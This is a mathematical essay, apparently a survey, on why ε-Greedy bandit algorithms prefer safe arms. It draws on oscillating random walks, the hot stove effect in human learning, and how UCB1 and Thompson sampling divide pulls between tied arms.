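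Comparing the two sides repairs the argument. Over $n$ rounds, a total above zero moves about $n(1-\varepsilon/2)$ times, and a total below zero moves only about $n\varepsilon/2$ times. With fewer moves it has fewer chances to cross. The probabilities of staying on the two sides are proportional to $1/\sqrt{1-\varepsilon/2}$ and $1/\sqrt{\varepsilon/2}$, so given that no crossing has occurred,

$$P(X > 0) \approx \frac{\sqrt{\varepsilon/2}}{\sqrt{\varepsilon/2} + \sqrt{1-\varepsilon/2}} .$$

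This goes to zero as $\varepsilon$ does. If exploration is so rare that a total below zero has hardly moved, it stays below zero with probability close to one, which favours the safe arm even more. The theorem's conclusion therefore stands, but it depends on $\varepsilon_t$ tending to zero, which the printed step 4 does not use.

The distinction matters for a remark in the 2022 version, where Haupt and Narayanan write that even if $\varepsilon$ does not shrink, the theorem still holds for the rounds in which the algorithm follows its averages. But the formula implies that with a constant $\varepsilon$, lever B keeps leading in a fixed share of runs.

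### A worked example with constant exploration

Suppose $\varepsilon = 0.1$ in every round. This is not a no-regret schedule, but it shows how large the effect is. The algorithm pulls lever B in 95% of rounds when B's total is positive and in 5% of rounds when it is negative. A negative total therefore changes only once every 20 rounds on average.

Suppose the total has just stepped from 0 to +1. If B stays ahead for the next 10,000 rounds, the algorithm pulls it about 9,500 times, and the probability that B stays ahead through that many pulls is about 0.8%. If the total has instead just stepped to −1 and B stays behind, the algorithm pulls it only about 500 times, and the probability that B stays behind through those pulls is about 3.6%. Steps to +1 and −1 are equally likely, so among the runs in which the total has not returned to zero for 10,000 rounds, B leads in 0.8 out of every 4.4,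 or about 19%.

A continuous process gives the same answer exactly. Keilson and Wellner (1978), in *Oscillating Brownian Motion*, define a version of Brownian motion, the continuous counterpart of a random walk, whose variance per unit of time is $\sigma_+^2$ above zero and $\sigma_-^2$ below. They show that if it starts at zero, the probability that it is positive at any later time is

$$\frac{\sigma_-}{\sigma_+ + \sigma_-} .$$

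The side with less variance gets the larger share. For lever B's total, the variance per round equals the probability of a pull, so $\sigma_+^2 = 1 - \varepsilon/2 = 0.95$ and $\sigma_-^2 = \varepsilon/2 = 0.05$. The positive side's share is therefore $0.224/(0.975+0.224) \approx 0.187$.

In the limit, the total is below zero with probability 81% and above zero with probability 19%. On average, the total stays at each value 19 times as long below zero as above it, so a total just below zero is 19 times as likely as one just above it. But totals above zero move more often and so spread out further, by a factor of $\sqrt{19}$, or about 4.4. The negative side therefore has $19/\sqrt{19} \approx 4.4$ times the probability of the positive side. Without this difference in spread, the positive side would have a probability of only 5%.

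Keilson and Wellner also prove that a discrete walk converges to this process. At each step, their walk moves by ±1 if it is at or above zero, and does so only with probability $p$ if it is below zero. If $p = 1/19$ and the walk takes a step in only 95% of rounds, it matches the advantage walk for $\varepsilon = 0.1$ except when the total is exactly zero. They could not extend the proof to more general steps. Peigné and Vo (2023), in *A functional limit theorem for lattice oscillating random walk*, prove a limit for integer-valued steps with mean zero, provided that the jumps towards zero have a finite moment of some order greater than three. At zero, their walk chooses at random between the two sides' rules, as ε-Greedy does when it breaks a tie, and they find that the probabilities used for this choice do not affect the limit.

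Symmetry therefore matters less than one would expect from the theorem. Lever C pays −2 with probability 0.1 and +2/9 with probability 0.9, or −9 and +1 in units of 2/9. The variance of its reward scales the spread of its total equally on both sides of zero, so the variance cancels from the formula. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the probability that lever C leads lever A also tends to 0.19.

The next table lists the limits for lever B against lever A at several constant values of $\varepsilon$. The probability of a pull, including random pulls, is $\sqrt{(\varepsilon/2)(1-\varepsilon/2)}$.

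| $\varepsilon$ | Probability that B leads | Probability that the algorithm pulls B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| 0.01 | 0.066 | 0.071 |
| 0.001 | 0.022 | 0.022 |

Both probabilities go to zero only like $\sqrt{\varepsilon/2}$ as $\varepsilon$ shrinks, so cutting exploration by a factor of 100 cuts lever B's share by a factor of about 10. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the algorithm pulls B about 2,180 times in 10,000 rounds, and its total reward has a standard deviation of about 47, compared with 71 for an even split.

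The 19% is an average over runs, and few individual runs look like it. Keilson and Wellner derive the distribution of the share of time that the process spends above zero, which is a skewed version of the arcsine law for ordinary Brownian motion. Lejay and Pigato (2017), in *Statistical estimation of the Oscillating Brownian Motion*, point out that it puts much of its weight near the extremes, so that many paths spend most of their time on one side. The probability that the share is at most $u$ is

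$$\frac{2}{\pi} \arctan\!\left( \frac{\sigma_+}{\sigma_-} \sqrt{\frac{u}{1-u}} \right) .$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, lever B leads less than 5% of the time in half of all runs. It leads more than half of the time in about one run in seven, and more than 90% of the time in one in twenty. The mean share of time that B leads is still 0.187, which agrees with the formula for all the moments in *On occupation times of one-dimensional diffusions* (2019). With constant exploration, the algorithm may therefore appear risk-seeking in a single run.

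### Simulations beyond the theorem

Haupt and Narayanan simulate cases where the theorem's conditions fail, setting $\varepsilon_t = 1/t$ and averaging over 100 independent runs. With that many runs, an estimated probability near ½ has a 90% confidence interval of about ±0.08, which is narrow enough to detect a strong preference but not to measure a weak one.

The theorem covers Haupt and Narayanan's first experiment. One arm always pays 0, and two others pay amounts drawn uniformly from [−0.5, 0.5] and from [−1, 1]. ε-Greedy soon pulls the constant arm almost every time. In another experiment, a safe arm pays 0.5 and a risky arm pays an amount drawn uniformly from [−1, 2]. Subtracting 0.5 from both arms turns this into a case the theorem covers, although Haupt and Narayanan present it as outside the theorem because the means are not zero. The strong preference for the safe arm that they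 find there is therefore not additional evidence.

Another test uses an asymmetric reward. The safe arm pays 10 and the risky arm's reward is exponentially distributed, with many small payoffs and a few very large ones. The text gives the exponential distribution a rate of 10, which must be a slip, because its mean would then be 0.1. The safe arm would pay a hundred times more on average, so choosing it would not be evidence of risk aversion. The comparison makes sense if 10 is the mean, and ε-Greedy then appears perfectly risk-averse here too. Haupt and Narayanan write elsewhere in the article that dropping symmetry leaves only imperfect risk aversion, but this run and the limit for constant $\varepsilon$ both suggest that it remains perfect, at least when one arm's reward is constant.

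The result changes when no constant arm is among the best. In this experiment, one arm always gives a reward of −1, and the rewards of three others are uniform on [−0.25, 0.25], [−0.5, 0.5] and [−1, 1]. ε-Greedy pulls the safest of the three tied arms significantly more often than the middle one, and the middle one significantly more often than the riskiest. It still pulls the riskier arms, so it is risk-averse but not perfectly so.

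In the last experiment, the safe arm has a *lower* mean than the risky one, yet after 1,000 rounds ε-Greedy still pulls the safe arm with probability above one half. Haupt and Narayanan reported a similar effect in 2022 when comparing lever B with an arm that always returned $-b$, for values of $b$ between 0.1 and 1. With $b = 0.2$, the preference for the safe arm lasted for almost all of the 500 rounds they simulated. For larger differences, the effect was small.

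A variant of lever B shows why the preference for A lasts so long. Suppose B pays +1 with probability 0.55 and −1 with probability 0.45, so that its mean is 0.1 and lever A, which pays 0, is the worse arm. B's total falls below zero at some point with probability 0.45/0.55, or 82%, and an algorithm without exploration would then stay on A forever. With $\varepsilon_t = 1/t$, B gets fewer than four random pulls on average in the first 1,000 rounds. When B's total is −1, a random pull brings it back to zero with probability 0.55, and from there the total has a 0.18 probability of never falling below zero again. So one random pull has only about a 10% chance of starting a lead that lasts.

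The algorithm is still no-regret here, since B's average eventually converges to 0.1. But the number of random pulls of B grows only like $\frac{1}{2}\ln t$, and with a gap this small, convergence may take longer than any realistic horizon. Auer and colleagues avoid this problem by multiplying the exploration rate $1/t$ by a factor that grows as the smallest gap shrinks, which requires knowing something about the gap in advance.

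In the 2022 version, Haupt and Narayanan express the strength of the preference as a certainty equivalent, the constant payoff the safe arm would need for ε-Greedy to choose it with probability ½ after $T$ rounds. Economists use the same term for the sure payment that a person considers as good as a gamble. A person's certainty equivalent does not depend on $T$ if their utility function is fixed, whereas that of ε-Greedy with a no-regret schedule must approach the risky arm's mean as $T$ grows.

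### Two noisy arms

The proof of the theorem does not work when both arms are noisy. The sign of the risky arm's total determines the leader only because the other arm is constant at 0. With two noisy arms, the algorithm compares two changing averages, so the state of the process includes both totals and both pull counts. Haupt and Narayanan note that their technique does not straightforwardly extend even to two normal distributions with the same mean and different standard deviations.

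The case without exploration is simpler and explains why the preference should be partial. Suppose an algorithm pulls each of two noisy arms once, then always pulls the one with the higher average. For each arm, let $M$ be the lowest value its running average would ever reach if the algorithm kept pulling it. The algorithm ends up on the arm with the higher $M$. If it kept pulling the other arm, that arm's average would eventually fall to its own $M$, which is below any value the first arm's average can reach. The algorithm would then switch to the first arm and never return.

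For a noisy arm, $M$ lies below the mean, and doubling the standard deviation doubles the gap. The riskier arm therefore tends to have the lower $M$. With normal rewards, a greedy algorithm settles on the safer arm in about 68% of runs if the other arm's standard deviation is twice as large, and in about 92% if it is ten times as large. The figure reaches 100% only when the safe arm is constant, so that its $M$ equals the mean.

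These percentages do not apply to ε-Greedy, because a random pull can lift a trailing arm's average back above the leader's. Haupt and Narayanan's simulation with three uniform arms suggests that the ordering by risk still holds with exploration. They do not prove that the safer of two noisy arms keeps a limiting probability above ½, or give a formula for that probability.

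## Avoiding an option after bad luck: the account from psychology and economics

ε-Greedy ends up on the safe arm because an unlucky average cuts off the data that would correct it. Researchers who study human learning described this pattern long before anyone proved it for a bandit algorithm. A person who drops an option after a few bad results will often end up with a steadier alternative, and an observer may mistake this for a dislike of risk.

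### March's simulations and the hot stove effect

In 1996 the organisation theorist James March simulated three kinds of learner that psychologists had used as models of behaviour. The first chose options in proportion to their average past payoffs. The second did the same but gave recent payoffs more weight. The third kept no averages and raised or lowered the probability of choosing the option it had just tried. None of them had a utility function. Oyarzun and Sarin report that in most of these simulations the learners chose a sure option more often than a gamble when the payoffs were gains. Under other conditions the learners could become risk-seeking.

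Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this mechanism the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and never again sat on any stove lid, hot or cold. They argue that any process that repeats what has worked is biased against options that at first look worse than they are. Risky options are especially exposed because their early results vary more, but the bias also affects new options.

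The bias weakens when a learner adapts more slowly, less precisely or with a less reliable memory, because the learner is then more likely to return to an option that did badly. But such a learner also stays longer with options that really are bad. A higher exploration rate in ε-Greedy likewise weakens the preference for the safe arm but wastes more rounds on inferior arms.

### A two-period example

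The original argument assumed that bad results make a learner avoid an option altogether. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2020) shows that the argument still holds if the learner only samples the option less.

Suppose a learner draws twice from an option whose payoffs are normally distributed with mean 0. If the average of the two draws is positive, the learner draws ten more times, and otherwise only once more, then averages all the draws. A lucky learner whose first average was +1 has a total of 2, and the ten later draws add nothing on average, so the expected final average is 2/12, or 1/6. An unlucky learner whose first average was −1 has an expected final average of −2/3. Both starts are equally likely, but the later draws remove on average five sixths of the lucky learner's error and only a third of the unlucky learner's.

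With a standard deviation of 1, the expected final average over all learners is −0.141, and Denrell finds that 58.7% of the averages are negative. More generally, suppose the learner draws $k$ times, then $h$ more times if the average exceeds a cutoff $c$ and $l$ more times if it does not. For normal payoffs with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected final average is

$$\mathbb{E}[\bar x_2] = -\,\sigma\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{c\sqrt{k}}{\sigma}\right)\left(\frac{\sqrt{k}}{k+l} - \frac{\sqrt{k}}{k+h}\right),$$

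where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density, the bell curve that peaks at zero with a height of about 0.4.

If the cutoff is zero, the bias is proportional to the standard deviation, so the average of a riskier, more variable option falls further below its mean. A standard deviation of 5 gives a bias of −0.705. The proportion of negative averages doesn't depend on the standard deviation, because multiplying every payoff by five changes no signs. Denrell's figure for a standard deviation of 5, 58.3%, differs from the earlier 58.7% only through simulation error, and the exact value is 58.5%.

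The cutoff can represent the payoff the learner could get elsewhere. If it rises from 0 to 1 while $\sigma$ stays at 1, the bias shrinks from −0.141 to −0.052. For normal payoffs, the bias is largest when the arms are tied, meaning the alternative pays the option's mean. The bias is positive if the learner samples more after bad results ($h < l$).

The general theorem covers any payoff distribution with a mean, here called $u$. If the first $k$ draws average $\bar x_1$ and the learner then makes $n(\bar x_1)$ more, the expected final average is

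$$\mathbb{E}[\bar x_2 \mid \bar x_1] = u + \frac{k}{k+n(\bar x_1)}\,(\bar x_1 - u).$$

The fraction is the share of the initial error that survives. If $n$ increases with $\bar x_1$, positive errors shrink more than negative ones. Averaging over all possible starts gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\bar x_2] - u = k\,\mathrm{Cov}\!\left(\bar x_1,\; \frac{1}{k+n(\bar x_1)}\right) < 0 .$$

Denrell's printed proof omits the factor $k$ in front of the covariance, which changes the size of the bias but not its sign. The revised version, Denrell (2024), adds that when payoffs are symmetric around a single peak, more than half of the learners end with an average below the true mean. A learner who gives recent payoffs a fixed extra weight has the same bias. The bias of a plain average disappears as the number of draws grows.

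### Bayesian and optimal learners

The learner in this example treats an average of 3 draws like an average of 12. A Bayesian learner, who starts with a probability distribution over the option's mean and updates it with each draw, relies less on small samples. Denrell proves that if the true means come from a normal distribution centred on 0, and the learners know this, their final estimates average exactly 0, no matter how the number of later draws depends on the first ones. This is because a Bayesian learner who could predict that more data would raise their estimate would already have raised it.

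Most Bayesian learners nevertheless end with a belief below 0. In Denrell's simulation, with a prior standard deviation of 1 and the same scheme of two draws followed by ten or one, 53.4% do so when the payoffs have a standard deviation of 1, and 57.7% do so when the payoffs are noisier. Denrell gives the variance of the noisier payoffs as 5, but 57.7% is correct for a *standard deviation* of 5. A variance of 5 would give 55.9%.

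Most learners can hold beliefs below zero while the average belief is zero, because the negative beliefs tend to be mild. They rest on little data, so the learner keeps them close to the prior. Positive beliefs are rarer but rest on more data, so they can lie further from zero. Most learners who simply compare their belief with a sure payoff of 0 would therefore choose the sure payoff, even though their beliefs are correct on average.

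*Adaptive Learning and Risk Taking* (Denrell, 2007) also considers a learner who chooses optimally when to sample. Even then, a risk-neutral learner may come to prefer a sure option to an uncertain one with the same mean and a symmetric distribution. The reason is clearest for a learner who discounts future payoffs. At some point, the expected payoff lost by trying the uncertain option again exceeds the value of the information gained. The learner then switches to the sure option, which provides no new information, and so never has a reason to switch back.

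Suppose for simplicity that such a learner abandons lever B for good once the total payoff from B falls to −3. After 100 pulls, about 24% of learners would still be on B, and after 10,000 pulls only about 2.4%. This policy is not no-regret, because if B paid +1 with probability 0.55 and −1 otherwise, it would be the better lever, but the learner would still abandon it in about 55% of runs. The policy can still be optimal for an impatient learner, who gives little weight to losses far in the future.

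### Skewed payoffs and forgone payoffs

The same 2007 article finds that negatively skewed payoffs, meaning frequent small gains and rare large losses, can make learners risk-seeking. Lever C, for example, pays +2/9 with probability 0.9 and −2 with probability 0.1. After six pulls, 53% of learners have not yet had a loss, so most learners rate C above lever A. The effect can be temporary, because with constant exploration ε-Greedy eventually favours A over C as strongly as it favours A over B. Someone who makes only a few choices may never reach that stage. With the mirror image of C, which pays −2/9 with probability 0.9 and +2 otherwise, 90% of learners start with a loss, so this skew strengthens the early preference for A.

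The article also predicts that people take more risks when they can see forgone payoffs, meaning what the options they did not choose would have paid. The investor who can look up every stock price in the evening has this full feedback. After $t$ rounds such a learner has $t$ draws from every option, whatever they chose, so a bad start no longer reduces the amount of later data. Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017) prove the corresponding result for bandit algorithms in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*. For a broad class of these algorithms, an arm's average is biased downwards unless the number of pulls is independent of the rewards observed from that arm.

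With full feedback on the two levers, B's total changes in every round, whether it is above or below zero. An unlucky total therefore recovers as quickly as a lucky one declines, and the probability that B leads tends to ½. The same is true of any two arms with equal means and finite, non-zero variances, because the difference between their averages becomes approximately normal around zero. An algorithm that always picks the leader would then be risk-neutral in Haupt and Narayanan's sense. Skew still matters in small samples. After five rounds of full feedback, lever C leads lever A in 59% of runs, which are the runs in which C has not yet had a loss.

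Denrell cites experiments and field data in support of the hot stove effect. Dittmar and Duchin (2016) found that executives who had worked at firms that went bankrupt or suffered other financial shocks later took on less debt and invested less. This fits the hot stove effect, but managers may also change their attitude to risk after a bankruptcy, or learn something correct about debt. Experiments that keep the gambles the same and vary only whether people see forgone payoffs test the mechanism more directly. According to the 2007 article, experiments at the time agreed with its prediction.

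### Learning rules classified by their response to risk

Oyarzun and Sarin ask which learning rules move towards safer options in every environment. They prove that the safest options are never expected to lose probability from one round to the next if and only if the rule meets two conditions:

- If all options have the same payoff distribution, no option's probability is expected to change.
- The probability of each option that the learner did *not* choose is a convex function of the payoff received.

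Since the probabilities add up to one, the second condition implies that the probability of the *chosen* option is a concave function of its payoff. A payoff of 1 therefore raises that probability by less than twice as much as a payoff of ½ does, so an option that always pays ½ gains more probability, on average, than one that pays 0 or 1 with equal chance.

The table applies three rules from the literature to this choice. Before the round, each option has probability ½. In the formulas, $p$ is the probability of the chosen option and $x$ is its payoff.

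| Rule | New probability of the chosen option | Expected new probability of the sure option |
|---|---|---|
| Cross | $p + (1-p)x$ | 0.500 |
| Roth–Erev, with both scores starting at 1 | $(1+x)/(2+x)$ | 0.508 |
| March's fractional adjustment for gains, with $\alpha = 0.5$ | $1-(1-\alpha)^x(1-p)$ | 0.511 |

The Cross rule is linear in the payoff and therefore risk-neutral. The Roth–Erev rule, which adds each payoff to a running score for the chosen option and picks options with probability proportional to their scores, is concave in the payoff. March's fractional adjustment rule for gains is also concave. His corresponding rule for losses is convex, which favours the gamble, but it also violates the first condition.

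March's rules based on averages also violate the first condition. Suppose two options both always pay 1, but the learner's current estimates are 0.5 and 2. Trying either option brings the estimates closer together, which shifts probability towards the first option. Such a rule can therefore sometimes be expected to move towards the riskier option. Oyarzun and Sarin conclude that, for any such rule, March's simulated preference for the safe option would fail for some payoffs. ε-Greedy also relies on averages and can violate their condition in a single step.

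Over many rounds, a rule that satisfies both conditions can still settle on a risky option by chance. Oyarzun and Sarin show that slowing the rule down, so that each payoff moves the probabilities only a small fraction of the usual distance, can bring the probability of settling on the safest option as close to one as desired. Their result requires that the safest option starts with a positive probability of being chosen and that the rule's response to risk does not fade over time. The Roth–Erev rule may not meet the second requirement, because its growing scores make later payoffs matter less.

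The rules can also match particular utility functions. A slow version of March's fractional adjustment rule for gains settles, with high probability, on the choice that maximises expected utility for $u(x) = -e^{-bx}$, where $b = \ln\frac{1}{1-\alpha}$. With $\alpha \approx 0.63$, $b$ equals 1, and the rule reproduces the choices of the person with utility $1-e^{-x}$. (Adding 1 to every payoff makes them all gains and leaves this person's ranking unchanged.) If B's payoffs rose by 0.4, less than the 0.43 this person would give up for safety, the rule would still probably settle on A, and its regret would grow in proportion to the number of rounds. ε-Greedy with a no-regret schedule would eventually switch to B.

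Variance requires a particular kind of response. Oyarzun and Sarin (2012), in *Mean and variance responsive learning*, find that a rule that reflects a preference for high means and low variances contains quadratic transformations of payoffs. The reason is that such a rule sees one payoff at a time and can respond to variance only through a term whose average depends on it. If the response is $x - bx^2$, its average is

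$$\mathbb{E}[x - bx^2] = \mu - b(\mu^2 + \sigma^2),$$

which is lower for the more variable of two options with the same mean. By this measure lever C beats lever B, although neither dominates the other. The quadratic term also has a drawback: once a payoff exceeds $1/(2b)$, a still larger gain produces a weaker response.

Oyarzun and Sarin start from a response to risk and work out which learning rules produce it. ε-Greedy, by contrast, has no concave or quadratic term, and its designers aimed only for a high mean reward. Haupt and Narayanan describe its risk aversion as emergent. Their 2022 paper does not cite March, Denrell, or Oyarzun and Sarin.

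### A biased estimate and a lasting lead

Explanations of why ε-Greedy favours the safe arm often claim both that the algorithm's estimate of the risky arm is too low on average and that the safe arm is in the lead most of the time. Haupt and Narayanan use both claims, writing that the algorithm keeps a pessimistic estimate after bad draws and that a random walk spends more time where it moves less. Their proof establishes only the second claim.

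Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, give an exact formula for the bias. For arm $a$ after $T$ rounds,

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat\mu_a(T)] - \mu_a = -\frac{\mathrm{Cov}\big(\hat\mu_a(T),\, N_a(T)\big)}{\mathbb{E}[N_a(T)]}.$$

An option's average reward is too low in expectation if the option tends to be pulled more when its average is high, as it does under most bandit algorithms. This bias alone doesn't create a preference between options. In an example from Nie and colleagues, a greedy algorithm tries each of two fair coins once and then pulls the one with the better result. After three rounds, the expected average is 1/16 too low for both coins, so neither has an advantage. Nie and colleagues prove that UCB-type algorithms and Thompson sampling also have a downward bias, so the bias cannot by itself explain why ε-Greedy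 is risk-averse.

A preference can also arise without any bias. The beliefs of Denrell's Bayesian learners average exactly zero, yet most of these learners would choose a sure payoff of zero. The *total* of lever B's rewards under ε-Greedy behaves similarly. Shin and colleagues prove that an arm's expected total equals its mean times its expected pull count, so B's expected total is zero in every round. The total is usually negative, but it is much further from zero when it is positive, which keeps the average at zero.

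The two effects also change in opposite directions over time. Under a no-regret schedule, B's average converges to 0 and the bias vanishes, while the probability that A leads tends to one, because an average only slightly below zero is enough to keep the algorithm on A.

The sign of the bias also depends on which average one looks at. The bias is downward for an arm and a round fixed in advance, but Shin and colleagues show that selecting an arm to examine because it has done well pushes the bias upwards. With the two levers, B's average is above its true mean of 0 whenever B leads under ε-Greedy.

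In a simulation by Haupt and Narayanan, ε-Greedy with an unbiased estimate came to favour the risky arm. The downward bias therefore cannot be the whole cause of standard ε-Greedy's risk aversion, because removing it would then have made the algorithm risk-neutral.

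## How UCB, Thompson sampling and variance-aware UCB divide their pulls between tied arms

ε-Greedy's preference for the safe arm is not a general feature of no-regret algorithms. UCB1 gives each of two tied arms half of its pulls, however much their variances differ. Thompson sampling divides its pulls in a way that stays random no matter how long it runs. A version of UCB that takes variance into account gives most of its pulls to the noisier arm.

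### UCB1 and the even split

Kalvit and Zeevi study a family of algorithms they call canonical UCB, which adds the bonus $\sqrt{\rho \ln t / N_a(t)}$ to each arm's average reward. Setting the exploration coefficient $\rho$ to 2 gives UCB1. They prove that if $\rho > 1$ and two arms are tied, each arm's share of the pulls converges in probability to ½, whatever the arms' variances.

The reason is that UCB keeps the arms' totals close together. Whenever one arm's total is higher, the algorithm pulls that arm, which shrinks its bonus. After many rounds, therefore,

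$$\hat\mu_1 + \sqrt{\frac{\rho \ln T}{N_1}} \;\approx\; \hat\mu_2 + \sqrt{\frac{\rho \ln T}{N_2}} .$$

If two tied arms had exactly equal averages, their bonuses would have to be equal too, and so would their pull counts. In practice the averages differ by chance. By the law of the iterated logarithm, the average of $N$ rewards with standard deviation $\sigma$ strays from its mean by at most about $\sigma\sqrt{2 \ln\ln N / N}$ in the long run. The bonus has $\ln T$ where this limit has $\ln\ln N$, so for any arm with a finite variance, the bonus eventually becomes much larger than the chance deviation.

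This argument works only if neither arm has a tiny share of the pulls, because the sample average of a rarely pulled arm could be far from its mean. Kalvit and Zeevi therefore first show that each arm gets at least a fixed positive share. They then use the law of the iterated logarithm to show that both shares converge to ½.

UCB1's pull shares converge very slowly. Suppose lever A always pays ½ and lever B is a fair coin that pays 0 or 1. After 10,000 rounds, B has about 44% of the pulls if its average is one standard error below its mean, and about 55% if it is one standard error above. After a trillion rounds, the figures are still 47% and 53%. Simulations of ordinary length can therefore look as if the shares never converge. Kalvit and Zeevi's earlier paper, *From Finite to Countable-Armed Bandits* (2020), refuted a folk conjecture that they never do.

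The condition $\rho > 1$ matters more for bounding regret than for splitting pulls equally. The regret bound that Kalvit and Zeevi use contains the term $\Delta/(\rho-1)$, which becomes infinite as $\rho$ falls to 1. They note that tied arms would still get equal shares with a smaller bonus, provided that the quantity under the square root grows faster than $\ln\ln t$. However, the algorithm would then explore too little when one arm is better. With more than two arms, they prove that all the best arms get equal shares if the others are clearly worse and $\rho$ is large enough, and they conjecture that $\rho > 1$ is large enough.

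UCB1 also ignores variance when the arms are nearly tied. If one arm is better by $\Delta$, its share $\lambda$ is approximately the solution of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\lambda}} - \frac{1}{\sqrt{\lambda}} = \Delta\sqrt{\frac{T}{\rho \ln T}} .$$

When the arms' mean rewards differ by 0.02, UCB1 gives the better arm about 65% of the pulls over 10,000 rounds, whether that arm is the safe one or the risky one. It therefore loses the same amount of expected reward in both cases.

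Kalvit and Zeevi's theorem is about each arm's share of the pulls within a run, whereas Haupt and Narayanan define risk neutrality by the probability of pulling an arm in a given round. Suppose both arms always pay ½ and UCB1 breaks ties in favour of arm 1. UCB1 then alternates between the arms forever. Each arm gets exactly half of the pulls, but the probability of pulling arm 1 switches between 1 and 0 and has no limit, so UCB1 would fail Haupt and Narayanan's definition. If the probability is averaged over rounds instead, UCB1 is risk-neutral.

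### Thompson sampling and lopsided runs

Thompson sampling chooses between tied arms very differently. Kalvit and Zeevi work out two extreme cases for rewards of 0 or 1, with the Beta distributions that start out uniform. Suppose the algorithm has pulled arm 1 $n_1$ times and arm 2 $n_2$ times. The probability that it pulls arm 1 next is

$$\frac{n_2+1}{n_1+n_2+2}\ \text{ if both arms always pay 0,} \qquad \frac{n_1+1}{n_1+n_2+2}\ \text{ if both always pay 1.}$$

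Suppose Thompson sampling starts with a uniform prior on each arm's mean and has pulled arm 1 90 times and arm 2 10 times. The probability that it pulls arm 1 next is 11% if both arms always pay 0 and 89% if both always pay 1. When the arms pay 0, each pull lowers the posterior for that arm's mean, which makes the other arm more likely to be pulled next, and each arm's share of the pulls converges to ½. When the arms pay 1, each pull raises the posterior and makes the same arm more likely to be pulled again. In that case every split of the pulls after $T$ rounds is equally likely, so one arm gets more than 90% of them in about one run in five.

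These formulas apply only to arms whose reward is always 0 or always 1. In Kalvit and Zeevi's simulations of arms that give a reward of 1 with the same probability $q$, the distribution of the shares quickly spreads from ½ towards uniform as $q$ rises from 0. *Stable Thompson Sampling* (Halder, Pan and Khamaru, 2025) cites the uniform limit as if it held for any two such arms with equal means, but the proof covers only $q = 1$.

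Han (2026), in *Thompson Sampling*, gives a much more general result for a version of the algorithm that uses normal distributions. It draws a value for each arm from a normal distribution centred on the arm's average, with standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt{N_a}$, where $\sigma$ is the noise level of the rewards. Han proves that the shares of tied arms converge in distribution to a random limit, which a system of stochastic differential equations describes. For each tied arm the system has two quantities: $u_a$, the arm's share of the pulls, and $w_a$, its accumulated luck, which is the sum of its rewards' deviations from the mean in units of $\sigma$, divided by $\sqrt{t}$. With time measured as $\tau = \ln t$, the equations are

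$$du_a = (p_a - u_a)\,d\tau, \qquad dw_a = -\tfrac12 w_a\,d\tau + \sqrt{p_a}\,dB_a ,$$

where $p_a$ is the probability of pulling arm $a$ and the $B_a$ are independent Brownian motions.

- The first equation moves each share towards the current probability of a pull. If an arm has had 60% of the pulls and now has an 84% chance of the next one, its share rises.
- In the second equation, the term with $-\tfrac12$ makes old luck fade, because the sum is divided by a growing $\sqrt{t}$. The other term adds new luck, which an arm gets only when the algorithm pulls it.
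- For two tied arms, $p_1 = \Phi\big(\sqrt{u_1u_2}\,(w_1/u_1 - w_2/u_2)\big)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. The expression inside $\Phi$ is the difference between the two averages, divided by the spread of the difference between the two draws.

The last formula shows why luck keeps affecting how Thompson sampling divides its pulls. Suppose two arms have rewards with a standard deviation of 1, and the algorithm has pulled each arm 5,000 times. The difference between their averages is typically about 0.02, and the difference between the draws has a standard deviation of 0.02. An arm that leads by 0.02 therefore has an 84% chance of the next pull. After 500,000 pulls of each arm, both figures are 0.002, so a typical lead still gives an 84% chance. UCB's bonus, by contrast, shrinks more slowly than the chance difference between the averages, so luck affects its split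 less as the pulls accumulate.

Because the equations use logarithmic time, the split does not settle within a run. Rounds 1,000 to 10,000 span the same amount of logarithmic time as rounds 100,000 to a million, so a run can favour arm 1 for a very long time and later favour arm 2.

Statisticians call an arm stable if its pull count $N_a(T)$ becomes predictable, meaning that $N_a(T)/n^*(T)$ converges to 1 in probability for some non-random sequence $n^*(T)$. Under UCB1, two tied arms are stable, with $n^*(T) = T/2$. Han proves that under Thompson sampling an arm is stable if and only if it is inferior or the only best arm, so two tied arms are unstable. The average reward from a stable arm is approximately normal around the true mean, so the usual confidence intervals are valid. In Han's simulations of Thompson sampling with two tied arms, the median of one arm's standardised average was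 −0.22 instead of 0. The average was too low in more than half of the runs, consistent with the downward bias that Nie and colleagues proved.

### Neutral across runs, lopsided within them

In Han's model, every tied arm's share of the pulls has the same limiting distribution, so with two tied arms, each has a probability of ½ of being pulled in a late round, as risk neutrality requires. But the split within a single run is often uneven. Halder and colleagues simulated 10,000 runs of 10,000 rounds with two identical normal arms, and each arm's share was distributed roughly uniformly between 0 and 1 across runs. If the shares are uniform, one arm gets at least three quarters of the pulls in half of all runs.

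Thompson sampling is a milder, realistic version of the algorithm that picks one arm by coin toss before the first round and always pulls it. UCB1, by contrast, favors neither tied arm within a run.

The difference matters to someone who experiences only one run, but it does not show up in the variance of the total reward. On the original levers, where A pays 0 and B pays ±1, the coin-tossing algorithm and an algorithm that splits its pulls evenly both pull B 5,000 times on average over 10,000 rounds, so both totals have a standard deviation of about 71. But half of the coin-tossing algorithm's runs end at exactly 0, and the totals of the other half have a standard deviation of 100. It loses more than 150 in about 3.3% of runs, compared with 1.7% for the even split.

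Han's theorem does not show how Thompson sampling responds to risk, because every arm in its model has the same noise level. If two arms have the same reward distribution, any algorithm that treats arms symmetrically, including ε-Greedy, pulls them with equal probability, so a test of risk neutrality needs tied arms with different variances.

Kalvit and Zeevi simulate two tied arms, one that always returns 0.5 and another that returns 0 or 1 with equal probability. They ran the Gaussian version of Thompson sampling 20,000 times for 10,000 rounds each, and each arm's share of the pulls still varied widely across runs. They discuss this spread and its effect on statistical tests, but not which arm gets more pulls on average.

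Han's equations suggest an answer if each arm's luck is scaled by its own standard deviation. The constant arm then has no luck at all. If $u$ is the noisy arm's share and $w$ its luck, the probability of pulling it is

$$p = \Phi\!\left( w\sqrt{\frac{1-u}{u}} \right).$$

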